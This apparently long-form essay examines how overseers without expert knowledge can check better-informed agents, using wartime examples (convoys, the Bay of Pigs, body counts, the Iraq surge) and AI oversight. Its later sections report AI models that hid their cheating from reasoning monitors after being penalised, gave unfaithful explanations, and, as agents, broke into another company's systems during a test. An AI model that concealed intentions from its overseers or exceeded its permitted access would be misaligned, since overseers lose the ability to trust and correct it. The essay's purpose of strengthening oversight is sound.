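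In February 1917 he tried again with a paper by Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, who called himself an outsider. Hankey pointed out that the navy always used convoys for its main fleet and for troop transports. It is often worth asking experts why they advise others against something they do themselves. Hankey also anticipated the reply that merchant crews lacked the training, and answered that the wartime services had taught much harder skills to less promising recruits. The admirals accepted his principles but objected that they did not have enough destroyers.

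The shortage looked hopeless partly because the Admiralty published a weekly return of about 2,500 voyages each way, which would have meant protecting some 360 ships a day in each direction. Officers in its Anti-Submarine Division, chiefly Commander R. G. Henderson, went to the Ministry of Shipping to find out what the figure included. To discourage the enemy, the Admiralty had been counting every call by coasters and short-sea traders of 300 tons or more. The ministry's records showed that arrivals and departures in the ocean trades, on which Britain's survival depended, came to only 120 to 140 a week, or at most 20 a day.

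For the recount, someone had to ask what counted as a voyage and then find a second source, neither of which required knowledge of naval tactics. Even without the recount, a civilian familiar with shipping might have been suspicious, because British ocean-going ships had made fewer than 200 voyages a week each way even in peacetime.

Other evidence was changing the admirals' minds. Since February, ships carrying coal to France had been crossing in groups, many escorted by armed trawlers. Of the 1,200 ships that set out in March, only three failed to arrive. The United States entered the war on 6 April, which offered the prospect of more destroyers. Admiral Alexander Duff, who directed the Anti-Submarine Division, recommended a general convoy system on 26 April, citing the coal trade, the Americans and the mounting losses. Newbolt writes only that the recount "no doubt assisted in some degree".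 Even on the correct figures, the Admiralty needed at least 70 destroyers but could immediately spare between 20 and 30.

People close to these events disagreed for decades about how much Lloyd George contributed. The War Cabinet decided on 25 April that he should visit the Admiralty to investigate. Duff made his recommendation the next day, Jellicoe approved it on the 27th, and Lloyd George arrived on the 30th. Yet Waters, a historian on the Naval Staff, writes in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (2023) that Lloyd George insisted on convoys against the Admiralty's opposition.

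The admirals quarrelled in 1931 over how convoys had been introduced, as The Press reported in *Wartime Policy, Admirals at Variance*. Admiral Reginald Custance claimed that a junior officer had contradicted Jellicoe and Duff at a meeting, and that Lloyd George had then ordered convoys. Jellicoe called this absolutely incorrect, saying that a prime minister does not give the Admiralty orders on technical matters. Custance conceded that Lloyd George had not given the actual order, but asked whether Jellicoe denied having opposed convoys at the meeting. In *The Convoy System*, a 1945 letter to The Spectator, Duff's widow called the story that Lloyd George had enforced the system "only half the truth". She wrote that her husband had wanted a comprehensive system while the War Cabinet was pressing for a partial one.

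The Admiralty changed its policy before Lloyd George arrived, though only after the War Cabinet had decided to send him. His questions had kept the subject under discussion for six months, and the coming inspection may have hurried the decision. But it was officers inside the navy who found the error in the count, using records from another ministry. An overseer's persistence may help most by giving better-informed people a reason to check.

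The experts had been wrong about the safety of convoys as well as the count. Waters reports that about 90 per cent of ocean-going ships were sailing in convoy by November 1917. Across both world wars, he writes, the loss rate for ships sailing alone was seldom less than twice the rate for ships in convoy, and was often 10 to 20 times as high.

### Churchill and the ship that was not in convoy

The same counting problem arose again in the next war. Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, noticed in the weekly statistics that a ship in a convoy bound for Gibraltar had been lost, and he demanded an explanation. The staff replied that the ship had left port in convoy, but its escort had turned back, under standing orders, at about the latitude of Saint-Nazaire in France. The other ships had sailed on without protection. According to Waters, Churchill wrote back, "therefore the ship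 was not in convoy!" He told the staff to compile the figures to show the value of sailing under armed escort.

Invented numbers show why this mattered. Suppose 1,000 ships sail under escort and the enemy sinks 5, while 200 sail without escort and the enemy sinks 20. The unescorted ships have 20 times the loss rate. Now suppose half of the unescorted ships, including 10 of those sunk, had started in a convoy, and the staff count them as convoyed. The loss rate for convoys rises from 0.5 to about 1.4 per cent, and ships sailing alone now appear only about seven times as likely to sink. An admiral reading those figures might reasonably send more ships out alone.

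Churchill could ask his question without knowing how to fight a submarine because he knew what the statistics were for and saw that one entry didn't fit that purpose. According to Waters, the correction lasted only some months before Churchill's own scientific adviser had it reversed. Waters gives no file reference for the reversal and plainly detests the adviser, so his claim needs more support.

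Plimpton's review of Cohen's *Supreme Command* quotes its description of Churchill's "incessant, close questioning of the staffs", which extended to the smallest details. Churchill did this because he believed that military staffs get into the habit of subordinating their own opinions, so bad news and doubts may never reach the top unless someone asks. He also preferred commanders who argued back, and he took their advice on critical matters.

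The questioning was hard on those who had to answer. General Alan Brooke (later Lord Alanbrooke), the head of the British Army, wrote in his diary in November 1943 that after two days of argument he felt like entering a lunatic asylum, and wondered why politicians imagined themselves experts "at a job they know nothing about". An officer can explain how the staff counted a lost ship in perhaps an hour, but defending a sound strategy for several days is much more draining for the few people able to carry it out. An overseer should therefore choose questions whose answers could change a decision.

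### What the Joint Chiefs meant by a "fair chance"

At the start of 1961 the CIA was training about 1,000 Cuban exiles to invade Cuba and begin the overthrow of Fidel Castro. President John F. Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to assess the plan. They wrote in February that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how differently readers took this phrase. David Gray, the general who wrote the report, had meant "fair" as a warning, like a grade of C. He told a historian some fifteen years later that the Chiefs had put the odds at roughly three in ten. McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled knowing that they thought the plan unlikely to work. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, thought the plan should have accomplished the mission. Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase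 in their briefings, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the plan. When the invasion collapsed in April, he wondered why nobody had warned him.

Gray gave his figure long after the failure, and hindsight may have lowered it. But the confusion at the time is clear enough, and Kennedy could have resolved it by asking the Chiefs what odds they had in mind. Gray still regretted not insisting that the report include a number.

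Kennedy could also have asked what would happen if the plan's main assumption failed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already written in the memorandum that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Without either, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. The CIA was counting on local volunteers and had packed weapons for 1,500 of them, but the Chiefs noted that nobody could estimate how many would come. A president with no military training could have asked why anyone expected an uprising, and what the exiles would do if there wasn't one.

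Other weaknesses were just as easy to understand. The landing force had not trained to land from the sea, and no such training was scheduled. Only 18 of the 826 men in the ground force had jobs in supply, and the Chiefs warned that supply would fail against even moderate, determined resistance. They had only second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight, and recommended sending a team of officers to evaluate them. The planners later moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, so Kennedy also needed to ask whether the February estimate still applied.

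A plan can look good at every step and still have poor odds overall. Suppose that the exiles had an 80 per cent chance of achieving surprise, then an 80 per cent chance of disabling Castro's air force, then an 80 per cent chance of holding the beach, and finally an even chance of setting off an uprising. These numbers are invented, but the chance that all four go well is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.26$$

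Someone who reads a favourable paragraph about each stage of a plan could easily overestimate the plan's chance of success. An overseer can guard against this by asking how likely each stage is to succeed if the earlier ones do, then multiplying those probabilities.

Numbers alone don't resolve an overseer's uncertainty, however. In April 2011 President Barack Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman recounts that the head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95 per cent and the agency's deputy director said about 60 per cent. Red teams assigned to argue the sceptical case put it as low as 30 or 40 per cent. Obama reportedly complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion".

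He might have got further by asking which estimates would change his decision. If finding bin Laden is worth *g* and raiding the wrong house does harm *L*, a raid is worthwhile when the probability that he is there exceeds

$$\frac{L}{g+L}$$

If Obama thought the benefit of success was three times the harm of failure, the threshold was 25 per cent, leaving aside the risk that the raid itself might go wrong. Every estimate in the room was higher than that, so he could have left the disagreement unresolved. If he thought the benefit and harm were equal, the threshold was 50 per cent, and he needed to know what evidence the red teams weighed differently from the CIA. His advisers could estimate the probability, but he had to decide how much harm a failed raid would do, because that was largely a political judgement.

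### How a novice can catch a better-informed agent

Checking a claim can take far less knowledge than making it. Computer scientists study this in the theory of interactive proofs, where a weak verifier questions a much more powerful prover. In a common illustration, an agent claims that one of two otherwise identical balls is red and the other green. The checker is colour-blind and can't see any difference.

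The checker takes one ball in each hand, hides them behind her back and either swaps them or doesn't, having secretly tossed a coin to decide. She shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, the agent can see the answer and is right every time. If they are the same colour, the agent has to guess and is right half the time. A bluffer therefore survives *k* rounds with probability

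$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

The chance of guessing right every time is about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and one in a million after 20. The checker becomes almost certain that the balls differ, though she still can't tell them apart and never learns which one is red.

The same method works on problems that are hard for everyone. A prover may claim that two large networks of dots and lines differ in structure, rather than being one network drawn in two ways. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles the labels on its dots and asks the prover which network the shuffled version came from. If the networks differ, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled version gives no clue, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. Proposals for debate between AI systems draw on the same body of theory.

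The method depends on the checker having information that the agent can't see or predict. In the two-ball test, this is whether she swapped the balls. A bluffer could pass every round if a mirror behind her showed the swap, or if she swapped the balls every other time and the bluffer noticed. She must also know the right answer to her own question, which she does here because she did the swapping.

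Experts sometimes make mistakes, so a test has to allow for a few. Suppose an expert answers such questions correctly 90 per cent of the time and a bluffer 50 per cent of the time. If the overseer asks 20 independent questions and requires 15 right answers, the expert passes about 99 per cent of the time and the bluffer about 2 per cent.

Overseers outside the laboratory can obtain private knowledge in several ways. They can plant a fault and see whether the agent reports it, hold back some test cases, or visit a unit without warning. They can also compare the agent's figure with a record that the agent doesn't control, as Henderson did using the Ministry of Shipping's records. But war seldom allows 20 rounds, and a bluffer has an even chance of passing a single question with two possible answers.

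Passing the test also proves only the claim being tested. An agent that can tell the balls apart may still lie about which is red, and an officer who knows exactly how many men he has may still want to fight the wrong war. These questions reduce the uncertainty caused by the knowledge gap, but reveal little about the goal gap.

### How people check an AI coding agent

In software, an overseer can sometimes find a test whose right answer they can work out without expert knowledge. Suppose an AI agent writes a program to total a customer's charges, but the program ignores refunds. Someone who enters a charge and an equal refund knows the balance should be zero, and will see the error without reading the code. Testing an ordinary example or a cancelled charge would not reveal it.

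*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) used this task and others like it to test how well people check an agent's work. The study analysed the work of 36 people with at least basic skill in the programming language Python. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks with a coding agent. In each round the agent produced one correct program, one that failed the automatic checks because of a fault, and one that passed them despite a hidden fault. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

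One participant did not attempt the last hidden-fault task, which left 71. The table shows how far participants got.

| What participants did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the automatic ones | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 15 | 20 | 35 |
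| Recognised the fault | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it after these steps | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Fixed it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Participants nearly always made an effort, but they failed most often at choosing what to check. In 23 tasks they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In five others they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the fault. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, then tested this gap in the evidence and saw the program fail.

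Evidence was not always enough either. In five tasks participants produced output that exposed the fault and failed to see what it meant.

Participants missed or failed to fix 43 of the 71 hidden faults, and rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those cases. Their confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 when they fixed the fault and 3.5 when they didn't. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they recognised the fault and 5.8 when they missed it. Because a reviewer's confidence is nearly useless for judging a review, a manager should ask what the reviewer tested.

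More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits the advice to learn the language of the work first, because familiarity with the agent doesn't help an overseer predict where the work is likely to fail.

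Feedback may have helped too. After the first round, participants saw how their three programs had performed. In the second round they made extra checks about as often as before but chose them better, and the share of faults fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Practice with the tasks may explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults (50 per cent) that came immediately after a task whose checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when a correct task came in between. Only six people supplied those 11 cases, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If larger studies confirm it, a mostly reliable agent would be especially hard to supervise, because each success would weaken the caution that the last failure produced.

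The overall miss rate depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the hidden faults in the billing task but only 8 per cent in another. The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. People may check more carefully when they expect to live with the result, but real programs are also much larger and can have faults in many more places.

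### Answers made to please

Repeated questions can change the behaviour of those who answer them. In Vietnam, the United States fought a war of attrition with no front line to show who was winning, so its leaders asked how many of the enemy each unit had killed. Officers knew that their superiors would judge them by this "body count". Units exaggerated, and some counted dead civilians as enemy soldiers. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed American generals who had served in Vietnam, and most said that units often inflated the counts.

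Asking how many weapons a unit had captured could also expose the problem. In an operation in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, an American division reported killing nearly 11,000 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. The division explained that it had killed many of them at night or from the air, and that many guerrillas carried no weapon of their own. Even so, a civilian overseer who saw almost 15 reported deaths for each captured weapon should have asked who the dead were. Captured weapons were a better check than the body count because a unit couldn't produce a rifle by inflating a report.

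*It is Always Right to Probe* (Garrity, 2002) summarises Cohen's complaint that Johnson and McNamara looked at the wrong details. Asking for a weekly body count could make an overseer feel closely informed, but it was more useful to ask whether killing the enemy at that rate was bringing the war closer to an end.

The Admiralty's figure of 2,500 voyages was also meant to create an impression, although its intended audience was German. An overseer who receives a figure should ask who produced it, for whom, and what happens to its producer if it is low. Using several measures and changing them without notice also makes them harder to inflate, because the checks are less predictable. The checker in the two-ball test must avoid swapping the balls in a regular pattern for the same reason.

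### Persuasive answers and unreliable explanations

An answer can also satisfy overseers without informing them. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The people being persuaded were not overseers examining technical work, and someone looking for faults may be harder to persuade. But the result makes it risky for overseers to treat feeling convinced as evidence that an answer is correct. Goldman's warning about polished witnesses applies more strongly to an agent that is more persuasive than champion debaters.

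The two-ball test avoids this difficulty because eloquence can't help the agent. The agent has to say whether the checker swapped the balls, and the answer is right or wrong. Overseers can likewise ask for short answers, such as a dated prediction, the result of a test they chose themselves or the contract line that supports a claim, and compare them with something outside the conversation.

An overseer can ask an AI system why it did something, or read the reasoning that many systems now write out before they answer, but researchers have found that both kinds of account can be incomplete or wrong. In one kind of experiment, they add a hint to a question, and the system often changes its answer to match without mentioning the hint in its written reasoning. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. The model worked out the rough size of the sum and its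 last digit along separate paths, then combined them. When asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school.

The model may not have been lying, because it may have no access to how it does arithmetic. People also give confident but mistaken explanations of their own choices. Either way, a plausible explanation may not tell an overseer what produced the act. Pressure can make explanations even less reliable. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to leave out the intention and often kept cheating. It had adapted to what its overseers measured, like an officer reporting body counts.

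Written reasoning can still be useful because systems sometimes state plainly that they are about to cheat. An explanation also contains claims the overseer can check. If a coding agent says it ignored refunds because the customer's instructions told it to, the overseer can read the instructions.

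## Bringing in outside experts

An overseer who can't tell whether an agent's answers are right can ask an outside expert. But the best-informed advisers are often the least independent, because people who know an organisation well have usually worked there. They may share its doctrine, have friends in it or hope to win contracts from it.

The overseer also decides what the outsider may see. If the agent supplies only a summary, it can leave out anything awkward. Raw records take longer to read, but an expert may find things in them that nobody thought to mention. The outsider's powers matter too, since an adviser gives an opinion while an investigator can demand documents and interview staff. An outsider with a veto can stop the work without answering for the result, so most overseers reserve for themselves the right to overrule the agent.

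### The Iraq strategy review

In late 2006 violence in Iraq was rising, but General George Casey, the American commander there, still planned to hand security over to Iraqi forces and cut American troop numbers. President George W. Bush doubted this would work. To reject the plan he needed an alternative, but he could not work out for himself how many more brigades the Army could supply or what they should do in Baghdad.

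Staff at the National Security Council, which advises the president, reviewed the strategy and considered sending more troops. Meanwhile Frederick Kagan, a military historian at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, ran a planning exercise with help from retired officers, including General Jack Keane, formerly the Army's second most senior officer. The group proposed using extra brigades to protect the people of Baghdad, and worked out where the brigades could come from. Keane made the case to Bush in the Oval Office in December, at a meeting Eliot Cohen also attended. In January 2007 Bush announced that he would send about 20,000 more troops, soon called "the surge", and he replaced Casey with General David Petraeus.

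In *The Right to Be Right*, Feaver (2011) used published accounts and confidential interviews to test two theories of civilian control against Bush's decision to order the surge. "Professional supremacists" want civilians to give officers an adequate voice and not to micromanage them. Feaver argues that if Bush had followed this advice, there would have been no surge, because his main commanders recommended against it. "Civilian supremacists" want well-informed civilians to direct the key decisions even when officers disagree. Feaver thinks that a president who strictly followed this approach might have provoked a revolt of the generals and lost the domestic support that the surge needed. He concludes that Bush's mixture of the two worked better than either would have alone.

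On this account, Keane was useful politically as well as militarily. Payne (2023) uses the surge and other Iraq War disputes to study how civilian leaders avoid a political penalty for going against the military. A president who can point to a respected general on his side looks less like a politician overruling soldiers. But this gives overseers a reason to choose an expert for the political cover he provides.

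Feaver served on Bush's National Security Council staff at the time of the surge, as Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* notes in describing the journalist Tom Ricks's attack on the article. He knew the decision from the inside, but he was also judging the work of his own office. Duck of Minerva's *Social Science and Bush Policy Towards Iraq* (2011) criticises him for studying only the surge instead of developing a general account of how presidents decide to deploy troops.

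The political scientists Richard Betts and Michael Desch replied separately in the same journal, in *Correspondence* (Betts, Desch and Feaver, 2011). Betts had found in a book on Cold War crises that officers influenced presidents most when they advised against using force, which makes Bush's decision unusual. Desch had argued in 2007 that civilians should go back to deferring to officers on military matters, a view close to the one Feaver says would have prevented the surge.

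Accounts also differ on how much the military opposed the surge. Owens, in *Our Generals Almost Cost Us Iraq*, cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that the uniformed military opposed it, insisted that Bush follow their advice and then worked to undermine him. But Rumsfeld wrote, in an article reposted by Hot Air (2008), that by mid-December 2006 there was a "rough consensus" in the Defense Department for sending more brigades. Owens was defending Bush against his generals and Rumsfeld had been running the department, so both had reasons to tell the story as they did.

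Feaver and Kohn reconcile these accounts in an article reprinted by the National Defense University. They note that distinguished military professionals advised Bush on both sides, and that civilian leaders soon learn, as Lincoln did, that they must choose which generals to listen to. Keane and Kagan therefore gave the president a worked-out case for one side of an argument that soldiers were already having. An overseer who hears only from the chain of command may never learn of such an argument.

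Violence in Iraq fell sharply after the reinforcements arrived, but scholars still dispute why. Some give much of the credit to Sunni fighters who changed sides, or to a ceasefire by the Shiite leader Muqtada al-Sadr. The result is only moderate evidence that the outsiders were right, though it is stronger evidence that Casey's plan was not the only feasible one.

An outside adviser can also damage the overseer's relationship with the agent. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, compares Keane with Maxwell Taylor, a retired general who advised Kennedy. Both men alienated the Joint Chiefs, but according to the website, Keane improved the exchange between civilians and soldiers while Taylor made it worse. Taylor came between the president and the Chiefs, so Kennedy heard less from them. Using an outsider to widen the discussion is safer than letting him replace the people he is checking.

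### The review of the nuclear war plan

During the Cold War, the American plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, assigned weapons to thousands of targets. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991) explains that the Defense Department first wrote a targeting policy and then translated it into the plan. Civilians helped write the policy, but officers at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, did most of the detailed planning. Burr's *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (2005) describes the plans as among the government's most closely guarded secrets. The secrecy that protected the plans from the Soviet Union also made it harder for civilians to supervise the planners.

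Around 1989 Franklin Miller, a civilian official at the Pentagon, began a review of the plan with the support of Defense Secretary Dick Cheney. Miller was from outside Strategic Air Command but already understood nuclear policy. His group obtained the targeting data, which let it compare each target with the weapons assigned to it, and found a great deal of redundancy.

A reasonable instruction can lead to an unreasonable number of warheads. Suppose that each warhead has a probability *p* of destroying its target, independently of the others. The probability that *n* warheads destroy it is

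$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, two give a 96 per cent chance and three give 99.2 per cent. For 1,000 targets, raising the requirement from 95 to 99 per cent therefore takes 1,000 extra warheads and destroys only about 32 more targets. If two targets are close enough for one explosion to destroy both, a planner who treats them separately also assigns twice as many warheads as necessary. These figures are invented, but they show why a civilian who read only the policy could not have found the problem. The policy might require "high confidence" of destruction, and the waste would appear only in the list of targets.

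By late 1990 Cheney had ordered a drastic reduction in the warheads assigned to various attack options and cut 2,500 targets, according to Nukestrat's *The Phoenix Study*. Some of those targets may once have been needed, because the Soviet alliance in eastern Europe was collapsing and many targets there no longer made sense. Still, Miller's group had a reason to look for waste, while the planners had little to gain from shortening a list that helped to justify a large force.

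Miller's method could show that the plan used more weapons than the policy required, but not whether the policy was right. The Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted McNamara's view that 1,000 weapons or fewer would be enough to deter an attack. It also reported that Cheney had ordered a very small group of Pentagon officials to re-examine the war plans, while other officials and outside specialists thought the subject went beyond the Pentagon's expertise. Reading a target list cannot settle how many weapons are needed to deter an enemy, because that is partly a political judgement.

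### Team B and the choice of experts

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed teams of outsiders to use the agency's secret intelligence to write their own estimates of Soviet strength. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the best-known team, Team B, which examined Soviet strategic aims. Its organisers deliberately chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the agency's analysts did.

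Team B sensibly criticized the analysts for counting weapons and assuming that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, when they should have studied what Soviet officers wrote. But the team overestimated Soviet forces, including the number of bombers the Soviet Union would build. It found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without using sound, and suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one that American intelligence had missed. Someone who reasons like this can treat both evidence and its absence as proof of a threat. The CIA later concluded that its own estimates from these years had also exaggerated the growth of Soviet forces, so Team B had pushed the agency further in the wrong direction.

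Goldman's rule for weighing experts explains why the choice of members mattered so much. A verdict is weak evidence if the experts would probably have given it whether or not it was true. Suppose a panel of pessimists would call an estimate too low 95 per cent of the time if it were too low, and 85 per cent of the time if it were not. An overseer who starts at even odds should become only about 53 per cent confident that the estimate is too low after hearing this verdict. If a panel of optimists would give the same verdict 60 per cent of the time when it was true and 10 per cent of the time when it was false, hearing it from them should raise the overseer's confidence to about 86 per cent.

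Team B had the raw intelligence and owed nothing to the agency, so it is not enough for outside experts to have access to the evidence and interests that differ from the agent's. The overseer also needs experts who might plausibly have reached the opposite conclusion. One way to test this is to ask them, before they start, what evidence would persuade them that the agent is right.

Access to inside information mattered less in Iraq than in the nuclear review. The dispute over Iraq was about strategy, so Kagan's group could draft its plan largely from public information, but nobody could have found the surplus warheads without the targeting data. In both cases the leader was able and willing to act. Cheney could order cuts, and Bush could send brigades. An outside expert who reports to someone without that authority, or without the will to use it, can only publish the findings and hope that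 others act on them.

### What METR saw at OpenAI

Outside evaluators of AI have gained much more access since 2025. That year, Anthropic provided existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with employees for a review by METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were also giving METR access to their most capable internal models by early 2026. The Decoder reported that in July METR urged companies to log misbehaviour by their AI agents and to let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious cases.

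OpenAI agreed to such an investigation after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They examined more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

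OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could not show how many agents had taken part or what the others had been doing. After METR noted this gap in its draft, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To test whether this set was complete, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, although some transcripts lacked part of an agent's activity.

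METR still could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also withdrawn from its own researchers. METR and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but said little about whether it would happen again.

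OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. For example, it limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. METR accepted no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Its investigators also admitted that knowing a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their main conclusions, but investigators who depend on companies' invitations are not fully independent, even when they are unpaid.

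### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only a finished model test too late, because a dangerous model may already have done harm inside the company. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but it gives a good example. The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, so a test just before release could not have prevented it.

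Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may criticise the redactions in public but not reveal what was removed. Anthropic plans three levels of access.

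| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | Seven agreed questions, using data supplied by OpenAI and interviews | Findings, after OpenAI redacts non-public information |
| Anthropic, first level | A narrow question | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic, second level | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly |
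| Anthropic, third level | Nearly what an employee can see | Much the same as at the second level |

METR is at the third level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is at the first level and is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, among them METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI did not mention that promise and presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord of September, a voluntary agreement by companies to work with outside auditors or evaluators. By late November, Anthropic had partly carried out its promise, while OpenAI had begun something more limited.

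### What access revealed, and what the public could check

A separate METR study shows how much difference access can make. From August to October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

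Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Both figures could be right, because individual productivity is not the same as the progress of a whole company. But an overseer who had relied on interviews alone might have badly overestimated the company's progress.

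METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it described a higher figure as plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public report would have had little basis for disagreeing about the threshold.

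Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had expected no substantial acceleration, which makes their finding more credible. They were more like the optimists in the Team B calculation than the pessimists.

Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the danger. His argument is reasonable, but the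 redactions leave the public relying on METR's reputation. A second evaluator with the same access and no connection to METR would help, because it could confirm or dispute METR's conclusion without publishing the evidence.

### Who chooses the outsider

Bush and Cheney chose experts to check organisations that answered to them. In AI, the company being examined usually chooses its examiner and sets the terms. This is normal if the company is the overseer and its AI system is the agent, since an overseer may hire whatever help it likes. But the evaluators also report on the company itself to the public and to governments, and in that relationship the company is an agent choosing its own inspector.

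Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes close to meeting this standard. Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, fits it less well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do careful technical work, but its favourable reports deserve less weight than its unfavourable ones.

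Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened employees may not tell evaluators about records they need to request.

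### What an expert can add without matching the agent

Keane could have commanded troops in Iraq, and Miller understood nuclear targeting. As AI agents improve, an overseer may find no one who can do a task as well as the agent. Outside experts can still help check the agent's work.

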